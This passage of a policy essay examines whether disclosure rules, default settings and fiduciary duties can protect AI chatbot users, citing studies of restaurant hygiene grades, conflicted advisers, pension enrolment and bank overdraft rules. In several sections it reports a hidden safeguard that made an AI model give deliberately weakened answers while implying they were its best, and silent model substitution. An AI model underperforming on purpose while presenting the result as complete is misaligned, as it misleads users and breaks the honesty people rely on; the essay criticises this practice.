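A disclosure improves someone's decision only if legislators choose the right facts and the company states them clearly. The reader must then find the text, understand it, see how it applies to them and be able to do something useful about it. If each of these six steps independently went right 70% of the time, all six would go right about 12% of the time (0.7^6). For online terms the chance is far lower, since only one or two software shoppers in a thousand opened the licence.

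Notices also compete for people's attention. Someone who could master one privacy notice still has to deal with a loan agreement, a pension plan and a hospital form, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that even well-drafted notices would fail because there are so many of them. In hospitals, forms about privacy and advance directives take up attention that patients need for learning how to take their medicine, and only about half of patients take it properly.

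A disclosure law can remove an existing protection. American courts sometimes refuse to enforce an oppressive term partly because the company hid it. Once the company has handed over the required disclosure form, a customer who never read it can no longer easily claim that the term was hidden. If a legislature made companies mention on the sign-up screen that their AI systems may weaken answers without telling the user, few users would notice the statement, but the company could argue in court that the term was no surprise.

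Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think that disclosure laws favour people who need little help. Comcast, an American cable company, told customers in its fine print that they could opt out of compulsory arbitration within 30 days. The few who noticed and opted out kept their right to sue, and every customer shared the cost through the price.

A reviewer of their later book objects in *Defending Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review) that they overreach and ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. They had already made one exception, for information as simple as the hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows.

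### The card in the restaurant window

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a card with their hygiene grade. Inspectors had been visiting for years, but customers had not seen the results at the door.

In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie compared records from before and after restaurants began displaying hygiene grade cards. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B. The cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, and Jin and Leslie also credited them with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning.

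The fall in illness was important to the argument because higher scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient once a bad mark could hurt a business. If fewer people were falling ill, the kitchens must have been cleaner. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted grading after the study came out, and officials often cited this result.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that the apparent effect of hygiene grade cards on illness did not hold up. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26 and found that Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak shortly before the cards were introduced, and that illness was already falling by then. When they applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the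 same "effect".

In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that foodborne illness had declined relative to California as a whole, but conceded that the decline was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. The finding could still hold if the cards had also improved kitchens in neighbouring counties, but Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider that a strong assumption.

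Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, so those figures are still good evidence that diners used the cards. Without the fall in illness as evidence, though, nobody can say how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens rather than more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project (2015) reports that Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. A simple public grade for AI products would have the same weakness, and it would be worse if the companies graded themselves.

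### Advisers who confess

In another set of experiments, disclosure left people worse off. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied advisers who had a conflict of interest because they gained if the person they advised made a mistake. Cain gives the details in a dissertation. Of the 147 students who took part, some had to guess the value of jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from a metre away. The others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. The jars held $18.16 on average.

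- Advisers whom the experimenters paid for accurate guesses suggested $16.48 on average.
- Advisers whom they paid more for high guesses, without telling the guessers, suggested $20.16.
- Advisers whom they paid more for high guesses, with a note in large bold type telling the guessers so, suggested $24.16.

Guessers who saw the note discounted the advice more, but by less than $2.50, while the advice had gone up by $4. They guessed less accurately and earned less than guessers who did not see the note.

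Cain and colleagues think that some advisers exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. Others seem to have felt that misleading people was fair once they had been warned. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports later experiments in which advisers gained if people chose the worse of two prize draws. When advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice without disclosure of the adviser's interest, and 81% followed it with disclosure. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure to follow the advice when they could decide in private, had time to think, or heard the disclosure from someone other than the adviser.

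In other researchers' experiments, disclosure made advisers more honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot, for example by letting people see afterwards that the advice had been outside the possible range. A doctor who prescribes a sponsor's drug usually has a plausible reason and may sincerely believe it.

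An engineer who had read about Claude's weakened answers would have been in the same position as the guessers. The safeguard's designers might also feel more comfortable with it because the system card mentions it. The second point is a guess, since a company with a reputation and a legal department may behave differently from students playing for a few dollars.

### Why the window card did better

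The note in the coin-jar experiment was short, plain and well timed, but it failed because the guesser had nobody else to ask and no idea how far to correct. A diner who sees a poor grade can go to another restaurant. A plain, timely disclosure is therefore not enough unless people can do something useful with the information. In one experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people did give less weight to a conflicted adviser when an adviser without a conflict spoke at the same time, but this worked only under nearly ideal conditions.

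Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure helps, it is usually because the people who must disclose change what they do. The restaurant owner may have been a more important reader of the grade card than the diner, since owners study the grade far more closely than any customer does.

A notice about a filter in the terms of service does poorly by these standards. It is long, and it reaches users months before the filter affects them, when their only option is to refuse the whole product. A notice shown when the filter acts, like the fallback notice in the Claude apps, is short and timely, and users can act on it. System cards and safety reports are neither short nor timely, but journalists, regulators and rival researchers have reasons to read them and ways to make a company respond.

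### Notices that people don't have to read

*Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (Calo, 2012) argues that critics have dismissed notice too early because they have mostly considered notices made of words and symbols. Calo also describes "visceral" notice, which people get from the experience of using or encountering a product. For example, electric cars are so quiet that pedestrians step in front of them. A city could put up warning signs, but regulators could instead make the cars hum. Similarly, legislators in Japan and the United States proposed that phone cameras make a shutter sound, so that people nearby would know when someone was photographing them.

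Chat products tend to make users less guarded. In a study that Calo describes, people answered personal questions more honestly when an online survey looked casual, with bright colours, a cartoon devil and the title "How BAD R U???", than when it looked official. A friendly chatbot is very casual too, and nothing in its manner suggests that a stranger may read what users write.

Calo also recommends showing people what a company has done with their own data instead of describing its practices in general. A chat product could show the deletion date beside each conversation and mark any that a classifier has flagged or an employee has read. Users would then see that a flagged chat is kept for two years, and they wouldn't have to find the help page to learn this.

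In a post under the same title for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2011), Calo distinguished between warning people before something happens, notifying those it has happened to, and reporting the totals to the public. His examples concerned police access to email, but they suit chat logs well. A company could warn users on the first screen that staff may read alarming conversations, notify a user whose conversation someone has read, and report each year how many conversations it flagged, read and sent to the police.

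The usual objection is that people learn to ignore notices, as they do with cookie banners. Calo thinks people may not learn to ignore experiences as they do messages, but presents this as a reason for more research. A company can also keep notices rare by announcing only flags, blocks and changes of model. Most people would then see few notices, and each would mean that something had happened. If the company announced every automated scan, someone who sent 20 messages a day would get 7,300 notices a year.

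Immediate notice would sometimes defeat the purpose of a hidden practice. A company should not tell a man who is planning a shooting that its safety team has just read his chats. It can still tell him later, and it can do the same for a novelist whose chats the reviewers read and cleared. American wiretap law similarly requires investigators to notify the people named in a wiretap order, normally within 90 days of its end, though a judge can postpone the notice for good reason.

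Notice in the moment comes closest to real consent for fallbacks and visible blocks, because the user can see the alternatives when choosing. It does less for logging, because the user has already typed the message by the time a notice about a flag appears. A watermark applies to every answer, so the most useful time for a notice is probably when the user copies the text to use elsewhere. The notice's wording would need care, because some people wrongly believe that copying adds the mark.

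### Notice without consent

In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, Susser (2019) argues that notices can be useful even though clicking "I agree" rarely expresses a real choice. People need to understand a great deal before they can sign away rights, but they can protect themselves in other ways with much less. Someone who knows only that employees sometimes read chats can leave out names or take a medical question to a doctor instead.

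Users can also benefit from notices that other people read. Privacy groups and regulators have the time and training to study long documents, as did the critics who found the Fable 5 safeguard in Anthropic's system card. Writing a notice can also improve a company's conduct. When a 1999 American law made banks describe how they shared customers' data, many had to find out for the first time, and some discovered practices they decided to change. But writing a notice doesn't always have this effect, since Anthropic described its hidden safeguard and launched it anyway.

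Regulators can also hold a company to a published statement. Few Character.AI users had probably read the company's promise not to sell personal information, but 42 attorneys general quoted it when they opposed the sale of the chats. However, a company takes less legal risk by promising less, so a law that relied only on published promises would reward vague ones.

Susser assumes that the law already forbids the most harmful practices, and would not let a notice excuse a company from responsibility for harm. Without these limits, a company could use the notice as its defence, as companies now do with the sign-up click.

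### What the law makes companies say

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known duties to inform people about AI. Under Article 50(1), the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people must make sure they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Under Article 50(4), organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must say that the content is artificial. So must organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under Article 50(5), people must get this information clearly, and no later than their first contact with the system or the content.

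These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to meet them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* (2026). Article 50(5) requires disclosure at the right time, but the fact disclosed is one that nearly every user of ChatGPT or Claude already knows.

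Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) points out that the duties fall on AI systems, not on the models inside them. A homework app built on another company's model must tell students that they are talking to an AI, but need not tell them whose model it is. Article 50(3) requires notice of emotion recognition, but the Act defines this as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The requirement therefore does not cover a classifier that reads typed words, such as the one behind ChatGPT's switch for distressed users.

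California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their systems generate, offer users a visible label, and supply a free detection tool. The act does not cover text, such as an essay a student writes with a chatbot.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. With each new frontier model, every covered developer must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any general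 restrictions on its use. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They may redact parts of published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety.

SB 53 would probably require a company to outline its biology and cybersecurity filters. It probably would not have required Anthropic to describe the hidden safeguard on AI research, which was meant to avoid speeding up rival developers and was not a published restriction on use.

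The table also includes SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, and the GDPR, both of which relate more closely to users' own conversations.

| Law | Who learns what | Logging | Filtering | Change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(1) | Users learn that they are dealing with an AI | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Audiences learn that a deepfake or certain published text is artificial | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
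| California's AI Transparency Act | Anyone can check images, video and audio for marks | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| SB 53 | The public gets a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model | Nothing | Safeguards against catastrophic risk, in outline | Nothing about a single conversation |
| SB 243 | Users who mention suicide get a referral to a crisis service, and the public can read the protocol | Nothing | Self-harm only | Nothing |
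| GDPR, Article 13 | People learn why a company uses their data, who receives it and how long it stays | Yes, in general terms | Only automated decisions with serious effects | Nothing |

None of these laws would have made OpenAI tell users in September 2025 that a different model was answering them. A regulator could perhaps have used general consumer law, which forbids misleading customers about what they are buying, but only afterwards.

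### Publishing the instructions

Companies have published some of what the law does not require, such as Anthropic's system prompts. xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. Grok had been bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the prompt. Two months later Grok produced posts praising Hitler. People who looked up the latest prompt found a new instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and xAI then removed the instruction.

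A behaviour specification is a longer document that sets out how a company wants its model to act in general. OpenAI has published one, the Model Spec, since 2024, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The January 2026 version of the constitution tells Claude never to give a deliberately worse answer while implying that it is the best Claude can do. It also tells Claude to let users know what it won't help with, even when it can't explain why, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

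Five months later Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard that treated users in a way the constitution forbids Claude to treat them. The company could have replied that the constitution governs the model's own choices, while the safeguard acted on the model from outside. That may be a fair reading, but it would not help an engineer whose answer the safeguard had spoiled.

A specification therefore covers only part of what users need to know, because the product also includes the classifiers, the router, the storage system and the people who review chats. A company could write a specification for the whole product, promising, for example, that no part of it will present a weakened answer as a full one. Legislators could then require companies to publish these specifications and have an auditor check the products against them. Most users would never open the document, and the auditor's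 report would not turn their sign-up click into consent, but companies would be accountable for breaking their own specifications.

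## Could default rules do the work of consent?

A default rule settles what happens when nobody makes a choice, so it covers people who do nothing, whereas a notice helps only those who read it and act on it. Few chat users change their settings, so whoever picks the defaults decides how the company treats most of them.

### Three things called defaults

In contract law, a default is a term that the law supplies when the parties have left a point open. If two American businesses agree on a sale of timber but forget to set the price, a court can fill in a reasonable one. The businesses could have agreed on a different price.

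A software default is the setting in place before a user changes anything. ChatGPT has a setting labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which lets OpenAI train on a user's chats. According to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), it is on by default for personal accounts.

Some people who call for "privacy by default" actually want a mandatory rule. Such a rule isn't strictly a default, because it applies whatever people agree to. The EU's duty to mark AI-generated text is one such rule.

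Default rules that only fill gaps in contracts would do little for chat users, because companies leave few gaps. A legislature could tell companies to delete chats after 30 days "unless the contract provides otherwise", but every company's terms would soon provide otherwise, and users would click to accept them as before. The law therefore also needs an altering rule, which sets out what counts as changing the default. Inheritance law has a strict one. People can override the default rules about who inherits from them, but normally only with a signed and witnessed document, so ticking a box on a web page isn't enough.

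### Making the better-informed party speak

Legal scholars have often assumed that a good default rule copies what most parties would have agreed to. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) calls this a "mimicking" default. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes instead supply a term that one party dislikes, which they called a penalty default. *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law* (Boardman, 2013) explains that the threat of such a term gives that party a reason to reveal information by contracting around it.

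Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A broken crankshaft had stopped a mill in Gloucester, a carrier was late in delivering it for repair, and the miller sued for the lost profits. The court refused to award them because the carrier had no reason to know that the mill would stand idle without the shaft. The rule works like this:

1. The miller knows how much a delay would cost, and the carrier does not.
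2. If nobody mentions it, the carrier does not pay for unusual losses.
3. A miller who wants protection therefore has to say what is at stake.
4. The carrier can then take more care, or charge more for the risk.

If carriers paid for every loss, millers would have no reason to disclose what they know. The rule favours the less informed party so that the other will share its information. Boardman notes that scholars still argue over which existing rules, if any, are penalty defaults. A legislature could write a new rule of this kind whoever is right, since the dispute is about how to classify existing law.

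A penalty default succeeds when companies disclose information in order to opt out of it. A preset that protects people depends on most of them keeping it, so it matters how likely people are to keep presets.

### How firmly presets hold

The best-known evidence comes from pensions. The economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its pension plan in 1998. Before that, employees had to sign up. Among people with a similar length of service, 49% of those hired in the year before the change had joined the plan, compared with 86% of those hired after it. Both groups were free to join or leave. Many automatically enrolled employees also kept the savings rate and the cautious fund that the company had picked, which few earlier employees had chosen.

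People often keep a default because changing it takes effort and they put it off, and some take it as advice. They are most likely to keep it when they find the options confusing or have no settled view, and both are likely when the choice is whether a company may train a model on their chats.

Website owners can ask AI companies not to train on their pages by adding a line to a file that the companies' crawlers read, but many leave that file to the firm that hosts their site or runs their online shop. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany. Where a firm opted its customers out of AI training by default, 60% to 95% of its sites carried the opt-out. Where owners had to switch it on themselves, at most 2.1% did. Different firms attract different customers, and Lawenda treats the figures as associations,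 not proof of cause, but the customers would have to be very different to explain a gap that wide.

Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets for its users "delegated consent". Firms' default settings account for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, so an AI company that reads these files learns mostly what a few firms decided. If thousands of Czech shops that were opted out by default have expressed no view about AI training, neither have the ChatGPT users who leave the training switch on.

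### How banks undid a preset

People may not stay with a default that costs a company money. In 2010 a new American rule barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments unless the customer had agreed to the service. Regulators modelled the rule on automatic pension enrolment and expected most people to keep the protection. Willis (2013) collected the results in *When Nudges Fail*.

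By the end of 2010, 15% of accounts at a group of large banks were signed up for overdraft coverage. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, 45% had signed up, and 66% had at the banks with the highest rates. By 2012, some large banks were signing up more than half of their new customers. These customers did not seem to want the service. In a 2012 survey, over 75% of people who had overdrawn in the past year said they would rather have a payment declined than pay a $35 fee.

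Banks used many methods to get customers to sign up for their overdraft service. They stationed staff beside cash machines to recommend it and telephoned customers who often overdrew. Some made customers answer a question about it before they could reach their accounts online. Almost half of those who signed up said they did so at least partly to stop the marketing, and 60% said they wanted to avoid a fee that did not exist. More than half of the people who had paid one of the overdraft fees did not believe they had agreed to the service.

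Willis concludes that a protective default will fail when a motivated company opposes it, the company has access to the customer, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. All four conditions hold for AI companies. They want training data, they control the interface, they often describe the choice in vague terms, and few of their users have thought much about training.

### How Anthropic changed its preset

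Claude's default training setting used to protect consumers. According to Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit*, the company did not train on consumer chats unless its systems had flagged them for safety review or the user had given explicit permission, for example by sending feedback. In 2024 ABC News' *One Tech Tip* described this policy alongside that of X, which had turned on a training setting for its chatbot Grok without publicising it and did not let users turn it off in the mobile app.

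In late August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would ask consumers whether it could train on their chats. Existing users saw a pop-up with a large black "Accept" button and a small training switch that was already on, reproduced in The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* (2025). The switch was also on for new users when they signed up, according to Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI*. Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September, then until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could go on using Claude.

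If the switch stayed on, Anthropic could keep the data for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered new chats and any old ones the user resumed. It did not apply to business, government or education customers.

Anthropic described the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to companies' terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate. Existing users saw a question before the new rule applied to them, unlike X's users, but Anthropic had preselected the answer. The company can't tell from the setting alone whether a user wanted to help or pressed the large button to get back to work.

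Users can turn the switch off later, but this does not remove their chats from models that Anthropic has already trained or is training, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that even with the switch off, if a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. The AI Downside reports a similar exception for ChatGPT users who have opted out. These are very loose altering rules, because a person who has refused training can hand over a conversation by complaining about a bad answer.

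### A thousand users and one switch

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 300 want the company to train on their chats while 700 do not. Suppose also that only 10% of people change a default setting that doesn't suit them.

| Preset | Users it doesn't suit | Users who change it | Users left with what they did not want | Users whose chats the company trains on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on | 700 | 70 | 630 | 930 |
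| Training off | 300 | 30 | 270 | 30 |

The 10% is a plausible guess, since 70 people in 1,000 matches the 7% who had opted out of training in the survey of chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite. The figure of 300 is purely an assumption, but "off" leaves fewer people dissatisfied whenever fewer than half want training, as long as equal proportions of unhappy users change each preset.

Unwanted training is also a worse mistake than a missed contribution. Someone who wanted to contribute their chats loses almost nothing when the company doesn't use them and can switch training on later, but someone who didn't want to contribute can't get their chats back out of a trained model. If unwanted training is three times as bad as a missed contribution, "off" is the better default unless more than three quarters of users want training.

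A company would push to have training on by default because, as the last column shows, it would then get data from 31 times as many people. A company that had to start with the switch off would keep asking users to opt in, as the banks did. If its pop-ups got all 300 willing users and half of the 700 unwilling ones to opt in, it could report that 650 users in 1,000 had agreed, although 350 of them had not wanted to.

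A plain question with two equal buttons and neither selected in advance would work better than setting the practice on or off by default. If 1,000 people were asked and one in 20 pressed the wrong button, 50 would get a setting they didn't want. But a company can't ask about every practice this way without recreating the cookie banner.

### A different rule for each behaviour

A default that users can change suits training on chats, because users want different things and one person's choice has little effect on anyone else. Training should be off by default, and sign-up should include one neutral question about it. For messaging services, *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) recommends opt-in consent to AI training, with periodic renewal. It also recommends that, where possible, people should not have to accept training to use an app or its AI features. Under a similar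 rule for chatbots, permission would lapse unless the user confirmed it, while a refusal would last. The rule should state that refusals last, because in September 2026 some ChatGPT users reported that their training switch was on again after they had turned it off. Others said that theirs had stayed off, and OpenAI said that it respects opt-outs but did not explain the reports.

Companies would lose useful data if sharing were off by default. Anthropic argues that training on consumer chats makes its systems better at detecting harmful content and less likely to flag harmless conversations. This is a fair reason to ask users for their chats, and it might persuade many of them, but it doesn't explain why sharing should be on by default.

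A penalty default would suit unannounced changes of model. The company knows which model answered and the user doesn't, just as the miller in Hadley v Baxendale knew about the idle mill and the carrier did not. The law could require the company to pay a user who picks one model and gets an answer from another, unless the company named the substitute beside the answer. A clause in the terms of service would not count. Under this rule, OpenAI could have avoided paying for the messages it rerouted in September 2025 by printing one line under each of them.

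The penalty would have to exceed the price of the message. A subscriber who pays $20 a month and sends 600 messages pays about 3 cents for each, so refunds for a million silent switches would cost the company only about $33,000. A fixed payment of $1 per switch would cost $1 million. Companies could try to escape the rule by selling vague labels such as "Instant" instead of named models, so the law would have to hold them to what an ordinary customer would take the label to mean.

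Under the same rule, a company that secretly weakened answers would have to pay every time, since announcing the weakening would end the secrecy. The penalty would work almost as a ban. But users would rarely know they had a claim, so a regulator would need access to the company's records.

A mandatory rule suits watermarks better than a default, because people who want to deceive their readers would be the first to turn a default watermark off. OpenAI's watermark for developers is off by default, and if developers behave like the website owners in Lawenda's study, few will turn it on. The rule should also forbid companies from putting a user's identity into the watermark, whatever the terms of service allow.

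### Is it paternalistic to choose for people?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Critics say regulators do this when they pick a default, because they expect inertia to keep people where the regulators want them.

However, a switch needs a default position unless the company makes every user choose. If the law doesn't set that position, the company does, and it has a stake in the result. Stone, in *Democratic Defaults*, describes a family of theories on which what matters morally is the parties' free assent. On these theories, the law may fill gaps in a contract as long as the parties remain free to set their own terms. A training switch that is off by default meets that condition, because a user can turn it on with one tap. A penalty default also meets it, because the company can opt out by telling the truth.

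Mandatory rules do override choices, but the case for mandatory watermarks rests on the interests of readers, so the charge of paternalism misses it.

Willis doubts that defaults can protect people from motivated companies without direct limits on what the companies may do. To make a protective default hold against a determined company, regulators may have to make it so difficult to leave that people no longer have much choice. It would be better to restrict the company instead of the user, for example by letting it ask about training only once a year while users can change the setting whenever they like. In the United States, even this could conflict with the constitutional protection of commercial speech, which limits how far the government can control a company's sales pitch.

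### Are regulators guessing what people want?

Under a penalty default, nobody has to guess whether users mind a change of model. Users who don't care can ignore the line under the answer, and the company loses very little by printing it.

To choose a default for training on users' chats, a regulator needs some idea of whether most people want it, but not the exact share. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, 82% of whom rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each participant also judged 30 hypothetical cases in which someone shared their chats. They found the sharing more acceptable if the company had asked first, anonymised the chats or removed personal details. The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference.

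Survey attitudes are weaker evidence than choices, and nearly half of these participants had discussed their health with ChatGPT. Another clue is that Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on business customers' chats by default, and these customers have lawyers who read the terms. But businesses also have trade secrets to protect, so their preferences may not match a student's.

A regulator could replace much of the guesswork with a test by requiring each company to ask a random sample of users a neutral question about training on their chats, then set the default to match the majority's answer. It could repeat the test every few years, since views may change. If most people said yes, the company could turn training on by default, but users who never touched the switch still would not have consented. If most said no, training would be off by default, and the company would not need consent from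 users who did nothing because it would not be training on their chats.

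## Would a duty of loyalty matter more than consent?

Lawmakers can set defaults only for practices they have thought of, and AI companies keep inventing new ones. The law has long dealt with powerful experts whose future conduct nobody can list in advance by treating them as fiduciaries, who must act for someone else's benefit and answer to a court if they don't. If AI companies had such a duty, they would have to justify each hidden behaviour by its effect on users, and users' agreement at sign-up would matter much less.

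### What doctors, lawyers and trustees owe

Fiduciaries owe a duty of care, which means working as well as a competent member of their profession would. They must also keep what they learn confidential, and they must be loyal, which means not using their position for their own gain at the client's expense. These duties come with the role, so a surgeon owes them even to a patient who arrives unconscious and cannot consent.

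*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications that legal scholars give for a duty of loyalty. The first is that patients and clients give power over their bodies or money to someone who knows far more than they do and could abuse that power. The second, which comes from economists, is that no contract could cover everything an expert may have to do, and clients couldn't check most of it, so a broad duty fills the gaps. Both apply to someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in their neck.

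Courts can be very strict about loyalty. In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him hand over the lease and the profits, although the child could never have got the lease. He feared that if trustees could keep such leases, few would try hard to renew them for the children they served.

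### Consent that a fiduciary has to earn

Clients can agree to things that would otherwise breach these duties, but a signature alone isn't enough. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted, a beneficiary who consented to a trustee's breach can still sue if they did not know their rights or the material facts.

Doctors face a similar rule. John Moore signed a consent form before surgeons at the University of California removed his spleen to treat leukaemia. His doctor used the cells to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. In 1990 California's Supreme Court held that Moore could sue, because doctors must tell patients about research or financial interests that could affect their medical judgement. A company that gives advice and trains its next product on the conversation has a similar second interest, and under this rule it would have to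 make sure the user knew.

Clients cannot waive some protections. An American lawyer may not represent both sides in the same lawsuit, even if both agree. Lawyers also may not have clients sign away future malpractice claims unless another lawyer advises the client. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a form in which a patient gave up the right to sue for negligence when entering the hospital. The court thought hospitals and patients could not bargain as equals because the patient needed the treatment.

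### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed extending these ideas to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014). He wanted to protect privacy without violating the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. Companies can argue that sharing data is a form of speech, but a lawyer who sells a client's secrets can't plead free speech, because the law may require people to honour the trust they have invited. Balkin reasoned that if Facebook is also a fiduciary for the information it collects, legislators have more room to restrict what it does.

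In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin added that the duties should "run with the data", so that anyone who receives it takes on the same obligations. That rule would have barred the contract in the Character.AI bankruptcy, which passed users' chats to a buyer without the old privacy promises. A buyer could still have taken over the chats and run the service, but only as a fiduciary.

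Balkin's proposed duties are lighter than a doctor's. They would let companies keep earning money from targeted advertising, and critics object to this.

### Khan and Pozen's objections

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) agree with Balkin that large platforms do harm and that the law should respond. They doubt, however, that fiduciary duties are the right response.

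A well-known objection to making companies owe users a duty of loyalty is that directors already owe one to shareholders. What is good for Facebook's users is often bad for its shareholders, so its directors could not always be loyal to both.

Tuch (2020), in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this misreads company law. Directors must seek profit within the law, and in Delaware, where most of these companies are registered, directors who knowingly make their company break its obligations are liable even if shareholders gain. A statutory duty to users would therefore bind directors much as a minimum wage does. The asset manager BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, already owes them fiduciary duties while its directors owe duties to shareholders. Tuch found no sign that courts or companies had seen an insoluble conflict there.

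Tuch's argument is stronger, but only if a legislature acts. Directors have little reason to take on such a duty voluntarily. A shareholder once sued Meta's directors for maximising the company's value while ignoring the harm to the rest of the economy, in which most of Meta's investors also hold shares. The judge dismissed the claim because directors' duties are specific to their own firm, according to the ruling published by Delaware Courts.

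Vagueness is a bigger problem. In *Radical Skepticism About Information Fiduciaries*, Piety calls supporters "a bit fuzzy" about how duties to users and to shareholders fit together, and Tuch accepts that supporters need to be more specific. Some supporters answer that the critics are too literal. Daniel Solove, who drew on fiduciary law before Balkin did, writes on the TeachPrivacy blog that he wanted to adapt its concepts, not apply it directly. According to LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties*, no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and the idea is useful mainly as a model for new statutes.

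A legislature that borrows the concept of a duty of loyalty still has to decide what the duty forbids. Until it does, companies can't tell what to avoid. They might protect themselves by making chatbots refuse every question about medicine, which would not help users.

Khan and Pozen also worry that the label would make a harmful business model look acceptable. If Facebook could call itself its users' fiduciary while making its money from surveillance, the public might stop asking for stronger measures, such as breaking up the largest companies. Mark Zuckerberg appeared to endorse the fiduciary idea in a 2019 interview, according to the Open Markets Institute's *“Information Fiduciaries” Idea Won’t Fix Platform Monopolies*. Tuch answers that a strict duty might force companies to change how they make money, and that critics should welcome this. Both could be right, because the label would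 protect companies from stronger measures only if the statute were weak.

### Why chatbots fit the idea better than Facebook does

Khan and Pozen drew several contrasts between Facebook and a doctor. Doctors give each patient individual advice, need sensitive information to do their work, and are paid by their patients. Facebook supplies access to a network, collects sensitive information as a condition of entry, and is paid by advertisers.

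Chat products look more like the doctor on each point. They answer a user's questions about their own marriage or rash. To do that, they have to process what the user types, though they don't have to train on it afterwards. And many users pay for a subscription, so the company has some reason to keep them happy.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases the duty of loyalty on how companies design chatbots. A company that makes a chatbot seem attentive and competent, like a friend or adviser, invites the trust people place in professionals, and Erickson argues that it should take on the matching responsibilities. Placing the duty on the company answers the objection that a tool can't be loyal. Under this duty, a chatbot on a platform funded by payday lenders would have to disclose that funding when asked about small-business loans.

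A chatbot can be easy to talk to without being an expert. Doctors can lose their licences and belong to a profession that sets standards, but nobody has settled what a competent chatbot would tell a person with a rash. A duty of loyalty is easier to define here than a duty of care, because a court can recognise a conflict of interest without knowing the best answer to a medical question.

### A narrower duty of loyalty

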